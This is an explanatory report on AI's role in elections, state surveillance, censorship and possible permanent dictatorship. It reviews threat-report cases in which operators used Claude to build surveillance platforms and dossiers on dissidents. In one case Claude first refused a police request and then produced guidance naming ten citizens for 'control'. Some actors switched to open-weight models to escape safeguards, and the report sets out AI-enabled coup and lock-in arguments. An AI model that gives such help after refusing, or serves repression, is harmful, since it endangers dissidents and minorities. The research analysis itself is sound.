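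Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections collected by *WIRED* magazine and found no intent to deceive in half of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive half, they judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. But their sample contained only cases that journalists had noticed, and looking at items one at a time can't show the advantage of using AI to make thousands.

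All three counts suggest that AI deception was uncommon in public view. They can't show how common it was elsewhere, because researchers had only glimpses of how campaigns used AI, according to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than two years earlier. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By mid-October its count had reached 220, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Researchers found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing. They missed ads whose AI content was neither disclosed nor obvious, and their count includes ads that deceived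 nobody.

Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024, so the multiple is large mostly because they had spent so little before.

About 90% of the AI-generated political ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026) concludes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not sway voters. The results make a large effect unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one, because Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) suspected that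 the real harm was deeper divisions and lost trust, which election results can't measure.

Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). People who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts, and the answers about when, where and how to vote were right about 92% to 95% of the time, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. Most voters did not rely on chatbots in 2026, but if they had, a 5% error rate on polling dates would matter.

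### The sceptical argument and the replies to it

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. A small group of people consume most of it, and they already have more than they can read. Most others rely on a few familiar news sources and rarely see fringe material, however much of it there is. More realistic fakes add little because crude ones already work on people who want to believe them, and tailored messages still have to reach their targets. The evidence since then, including the low engagement recorded in threat reports and the tiny gain from tailoring, mostly supports their argument.

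The argument is weakest when AI does more than increase the number of posts. In the contest with human experts, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. So once people engage, their preferences are less fixed than the argument implies. Getting them to engage is still difficult, but a company whose chatbot already has a huge audience could slant the chatbot's political answers without needing to find one.

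Coordinated AI agents might also get around the limits on reach. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 that an operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, join real communities and make a fringe view look popular. Such personas would gain people's trust by becoming familiar to them. This is a forecast, though the impersonation of an Iranian activist on Telegram shows that one part of it already works. That case doesn't show that anyone can do it at scale without platforms noticing.

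AI can do harm even when nobody believes a fake. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

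That exception may not last, because the experiments predate today's video generators. Researchers at Utah Valley University found that viewers rated deepfakes as at least as credible as real videos, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. If voters learn they can't tell the two apart, "that video is fake" becomes a more plausible excuse. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and politicians denied scandals long before AI. But the argument about demand doesn't apply here, since many voters want to hear that their candidate is innocent.

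### Countermeasures

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and X, signed an accord against deceptive AI in that year's elections. They promised to work on detecting such content, tracing its origin and responding to it on their platforms. The accord was voluntary and set no penalties. The year was quieter than many had feared, but that is poor evidence that the accord worked, because propagandists had little need of AI anyway. Chatbots were still making election deepfakes in October 2026, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), which draws on tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

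In 2024 California passed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes. One required large platforms to remove or label them, and the other prohibited people from distributing them near an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert with a clone of Harris's voice, challenged both laws, and X joined the case against the first. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post. The judge struck down the second for violating freedom of speech. Because the courts intervened so early, there is little evidence of whether either law would have reduced deception.

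Disclosure rules are less restrictive. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that at least 29 states now prohibit or restrict AI in campaign adverts. Yet Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blame the patchwork of state laws.

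Labels have little effect even when they appear. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) describes an experiment in which labels slightly lowered people's opinion of the candidate who had used AI, and many viewers didn't notice them. Other research has found that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. A label can therefore make voters think less of an honest campaign without protecting them from a dishonest one.

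Provenance systems try to make labelling automatic. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or image generator attaches a signed record of where a file came from, and software can check whether anyone has altered the file since. The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't carry it and many platforms remove it. When *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users that the video was not real footage. Provenance may be more useful against the liar's dividend, since a politician would find it harder to dismiss a real video as fake if it had an intact record from the camera.

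Watermarks are part of the content itself. Google's SynthID marks text by using a secret key to slightly shift the model's choice among likely next words. No single choice looks odd, but a detector with the key can find the pattern across a long enough passage. Paraphrasing or translating the text weakens the pattern, and translation is one of the most common uses of AI in influence operations. Someone running an open-weight model can also leave the watermark out. Ordinary chatbots can't replace a proper detector, since most of those the Brennan Center tested couldn't identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

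AI persuasion itself has the best experimental evidence of any countermeasure. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, while it hardly changed in a control group that discussed a neutral topic. The effect was just as strong two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and found none false.

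These dialogues share a weakness with AI propaganda, because someone must persuade believers to take part. Later experiments have shown that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, and participants in the contest between AI and human experts were largely unable to tell the AI's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

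## How much does AI add to state surveillance and censorship?

The limits on reach that hold back AI propaganda don't apply to surveillance, because a state can watch people without getting their attention. AI mainly changes the analysis stage of surveillance. In the 2010s, machine learning made it cheap to recognise faces and sort records, and language models have since made it cheap to understand what people write and say.

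### Recognising faces and flagging suspects

A facial recognition system turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and is trained to give similar lists for different pictures of the same person. To identify someone on camera, it compares their list with lists made from stored photographs, such as a country's identity-card photographs, and reports any that are close enough. Police officers could always identify a few wanted people by sight, but the system does this for everyone who walks past and can record where each of them has been.

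The best-documented use of such tools for repression is in Xinjiang, in north-western China, where the government has detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in "political education" camps. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records on residents. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a security company reverse-engineered the phone app that connects officials to the platform. Officials enter personal details, from the colour of someone's car to their exact height, and the app links them to the person's identity number. The platform adds the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles. It flags people who use more electricity than normal, carry a phone registered to someone else or leave their home area without permission. Officials then investigate the people flagged, and some are sent to the camps.

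Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture, Aksu, whom the platform had apparently flagged before officials assessed them. The investigators never connected to the platform's servers, so they could see what it looked for but not how many detentions depended on it. Officials still did much of the work by hand, visiting homes and typing in the answers. Several of the triggers need only a simple rule and a shared database, so a good part of the added capability may have come from combining records rather than from AI.

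Such a platform can be useful to a repressive state even if it is inaccurate. Wrongly flagging 1% of Xinjiang's 13 million Muslims would produce 130,000 false suspects, which would overwhelm a police force that had to justify each arrest in court. This is a much smaller problem for a government that detains people without trial and would rather hold too many than too few.

### Police purchases and protest

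In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition prevents unrest. They matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition in the same prefectures. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

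It is harder to show that the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. The researchers therefore used the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people take to the streets, and the police can't control them. The main estimate was roughly

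unrest = 0.92*W* − 0.23*WA* + other terms,

where *W* is the unrest that the weather would lead one to expect and *A* is the stock of facial recognition that local police already had, both in standard deviations from the average. With an average stock (*A* = 0), each extra unit of *W* brings 0.92 units of unrest. With a stock one standard deviation higher (*A* = 1), it brings only 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction was larger where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run places.

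This is the best evidence that AI surveillance helps a government keep control. It is not conclusive, because although the weather was random, police did not choose at random where to install the technology, and the main estimate is only just statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Some of the benefit came from saving labour, since police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later and gave more of the new hires desk jobs.

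Chinese companies also sell surveillance technology abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by China and 215 by the United States. The average autocracy or weak democracy had made 2.2 deals with China and 0.8 with the United States, while the average strong democracy had made 1.6 with China and 2.4 with the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. This doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a government that is dismantling democratic institutions has other reasons to buy surveillance equipment. The study also counted deals without measuring their size or how well the equipment worked.

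China also buys surveillance technology from abroad. Biometric Update's *American companies fed China’s growing surveillance network, report shows* summarises an Associated Press investigation, which found that American firms had sold servers, analytics and biometric systems that Chinese police use to monitor citizens.

### Mass spying

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance from spying. A detective who keeps someone under surveillance reports where they went and whom they met, while one who spies on them plants a microphone and reports what they said. The internet made surveillance of whole populations cheap, because phones and websites record movements and contacts automatically. Recording conversations became cheap too, but someone still had to listen to them. Schneier (2026),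 in *AI and Spying*, argues that AI is about to remove the need for a human listener, because it can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic.

The need for human listeners severely limited phone surveillance. Mali has about 25 million SIM cards. If each made one three-minute call a day, listening to all the calls would take 1.25 million hours, or about 156,000 people working eight-hour days. The Stasi, East Germany's exceptionally large secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees. A language model can process automatic transcripts of the calls without these listeners, although it will misinterpret some of them.

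One surveillance case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is from Mali, where a single consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service that covers all three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption. A language model can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that component. Claude designed the software but did not analyse the intercepted material, which was done by models running on the service's own machines. AI therefore helped both with the engineering, which would once have taken a team or an expensive foreign supplier, and with the analysis, as Schneier predicted. But the platform is useful only because the state can tap the networks, an ability it did not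 get from AI.

A Chinese religious-affairs office used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Each dossier had a section for anything that could give officials leverage over the person. Anthropic reports that the work once occupied many teams of analysts and that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. This is the clearest claim in any of the cases that AI added to state surveillance, but Anthropic doesn't give the earlier number of staff or investigations, so readers can't calculate the size of the gain. The number of dossiers also doesn't show whether they were accurate or whether anyone read them.

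In Iran, a security organisation used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At ten seconds a tweet, one person could have read them all in about 11 weeks, so AI saved time on work a small team could have done. A second Iranian unit used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media users. Both units supplied data to a central case-management system in which each person's file had a tab for "action".

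AI added more depth to an operation against Uyghurs in Syria. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to search messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people with money troubles or family still in Xinjiang. The operator then tried to recruit informants, using Claude to draft messages in Syrian dialect and translate the replies. Without AI, this work would have required at least a trained linguist.

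All these operators used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable and Mythos, so open-weight models could do much of the same work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some actors had moved to such models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. In Mali, the ban stopped the consultant's development work but did not affect the platform, which was already running on local models.

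Klein thinks AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. The cases support this, since the targets were dissidents, minorities and exiles whom these governments have watched for decades. But lower costs may lead governments to watch less prominent people too. An office that can compile only a hundred dossiers a month will probably concentrate on bishops, while one that can compile thousands can also profile members of their congregations. The Chinese office did profile private citizens as well as religious leaders, though it may have done so before it had AI.

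None of the cases shows that more people were punished because of AI. A Chinese police case comes closest. Claude first refused to help, but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to them. The Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. To measure how much AI increases repression, researchers would need detention records from similar offices with and without these tools, and only the governments have those records.

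### Censorship in posts and chatbots

Censors have long blocked posts that contain particular words, but people easily evade this with misspellings and puns. A language model can classify a post by its meaning, so it can catch a banned idea expressed in unfamiliar words. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the Chinese Communist Party already uses language models to automate censorship. How many more posts the party removes as a result is unknown.

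China also censors what chatbots say. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that undermines national unity or incites people to overturn the socialist system. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. A 2024 technical standard for these requirements, TC260-003, tells companies to keep one set of questions that their model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't comply by making its model refuse every political question.

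Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released in China and the United States between 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. No American model refused more than 3%. The Chinese models also gave some false answers. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

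The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model from before the 2023 rules took effect. But Pan and Xu warn that they can't prove the rules caused the refusals, partly because decades of censorship have also shaped the Chinese text that models are trained on.

A later experiment with newer models comes closer to isolating the effect of politics on refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about Beijing and Shanghai than requests about Washington and Atlanta or two invented cities. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise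 people than to help express an opinion, even when the people wanted to support the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring crowds together.

Chatbot censorship is harder to notice than search engine filtering, though it may not suppress more information. As Liu and colleagues point out, researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the person who asked sees a refusal. A false answer is even harder to notice, because that person may not realise that anything is missing. Chatbots also help people write letters, translate and plan events, so a refusal can obstruct work that platform censorship did not affect.

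Some of these restrictions remain when people abroad download the models, though their strength depends on the language. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. American companies have no duty to enforce Beijing's line, so the most likely cause is the Chinese text in the models' training data.

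### Biometric surveillance in democracies

Democracies use many of the same tools. Clearview AI, an American company, has copied tens of billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. A police officer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back matching photographs with links to where they appeared. This expands the data police can draw on as well as their ability to analyze it, because they can search for people who have never been in a government database.

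Regulators have restricted Clearview without stopping it. Under a 2022 settlement, it may not sell its database to most private companies in the United States, but police forces there can still buy access. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, after France, Italy and Greece had each fined it €20 million. Clearview, which has no office in the European Union, disputes that European law applies to it. In October 2025, a British tribunal ruled that the company falls under the United Kingdom's data protection law.

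The EU's AI Act goes further than data protection law. Monique Taylor, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, describes the EU as the first major political actor to set enforceable limits on biometric surveillance. Since February 2025 the act has banned companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as Clearview does. It has also banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Countries must pass their own laws to use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

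The act allows considerable surveillance. It doesn't cover systems used only for national security, and it lets police search recorded footage under looser conditions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those conditions, until as late as December 2027. Elsewhere, police face fewer limits. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* mentions live facial recognition vans used by 13 British police forces and a private network of number-plate cameras in the United States.

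Tokson (2025) argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that AI policing could push democracies towards authoritarianism. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in electoral institutions when mature democracies imported Chinese surveillance technology. That is somewhat reassuring, but their trade data end in 2021, before language models could analyse what people say. A camera network also outlasts the government that installed it, so a later government with fewer scruples would inherit it.

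### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China relaxed their rule after Stalin and Mao died because the next leaders were less committed, and the example of richer, freer countries weakened their faith further. Caplan feared that new technology could remove these weaknesses. His personal guess, made without a model, was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

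Later writers have given AI a larger part. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader with AI soldiers and officials would no longer need the cooperation of human ones. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI systems could store a ruler's goals without error and go on enforcing them for millions of years. Put together, the argument has four steps:

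1. AI surveillance finds opponents before they can organise.
2. AI takes over the work of soldiers, police and officials, so that nobody is in a position to refuse orders.
3. AI systems that remain loyal to the ruler's goals stay in control after the ruler dies.
4. No outside power is able to defeat the regime or offer its people an alternative.

Some evidence supports the first step, since facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest in China, though it did not end it. The second step has barely begun. AI has replaced some analysts, but a regime still needs people to make arrests and guard prisons, and those people can change sides. The third step requires AI that keeps to its goals for generations, and today's developers can't make a model follow its instructions in every conversation.

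The fourth step is the weakest, because controlling its own population gives a regime no control over other countries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such a system, or that something similar gives it overwhelming force. A dictatorship might not need world domination if nuclear weapons kept invaders out, but it would then have to keep pace with its rivals indefinitely. Repression may hinder that less than people once assumed. *AI-tocracy* reports that Chinese firms that won police contracts after unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, including commercial products. But this evidence covers one industry over a few years, and a permanent dictatorship would have to keep up in every important technology for centuries.
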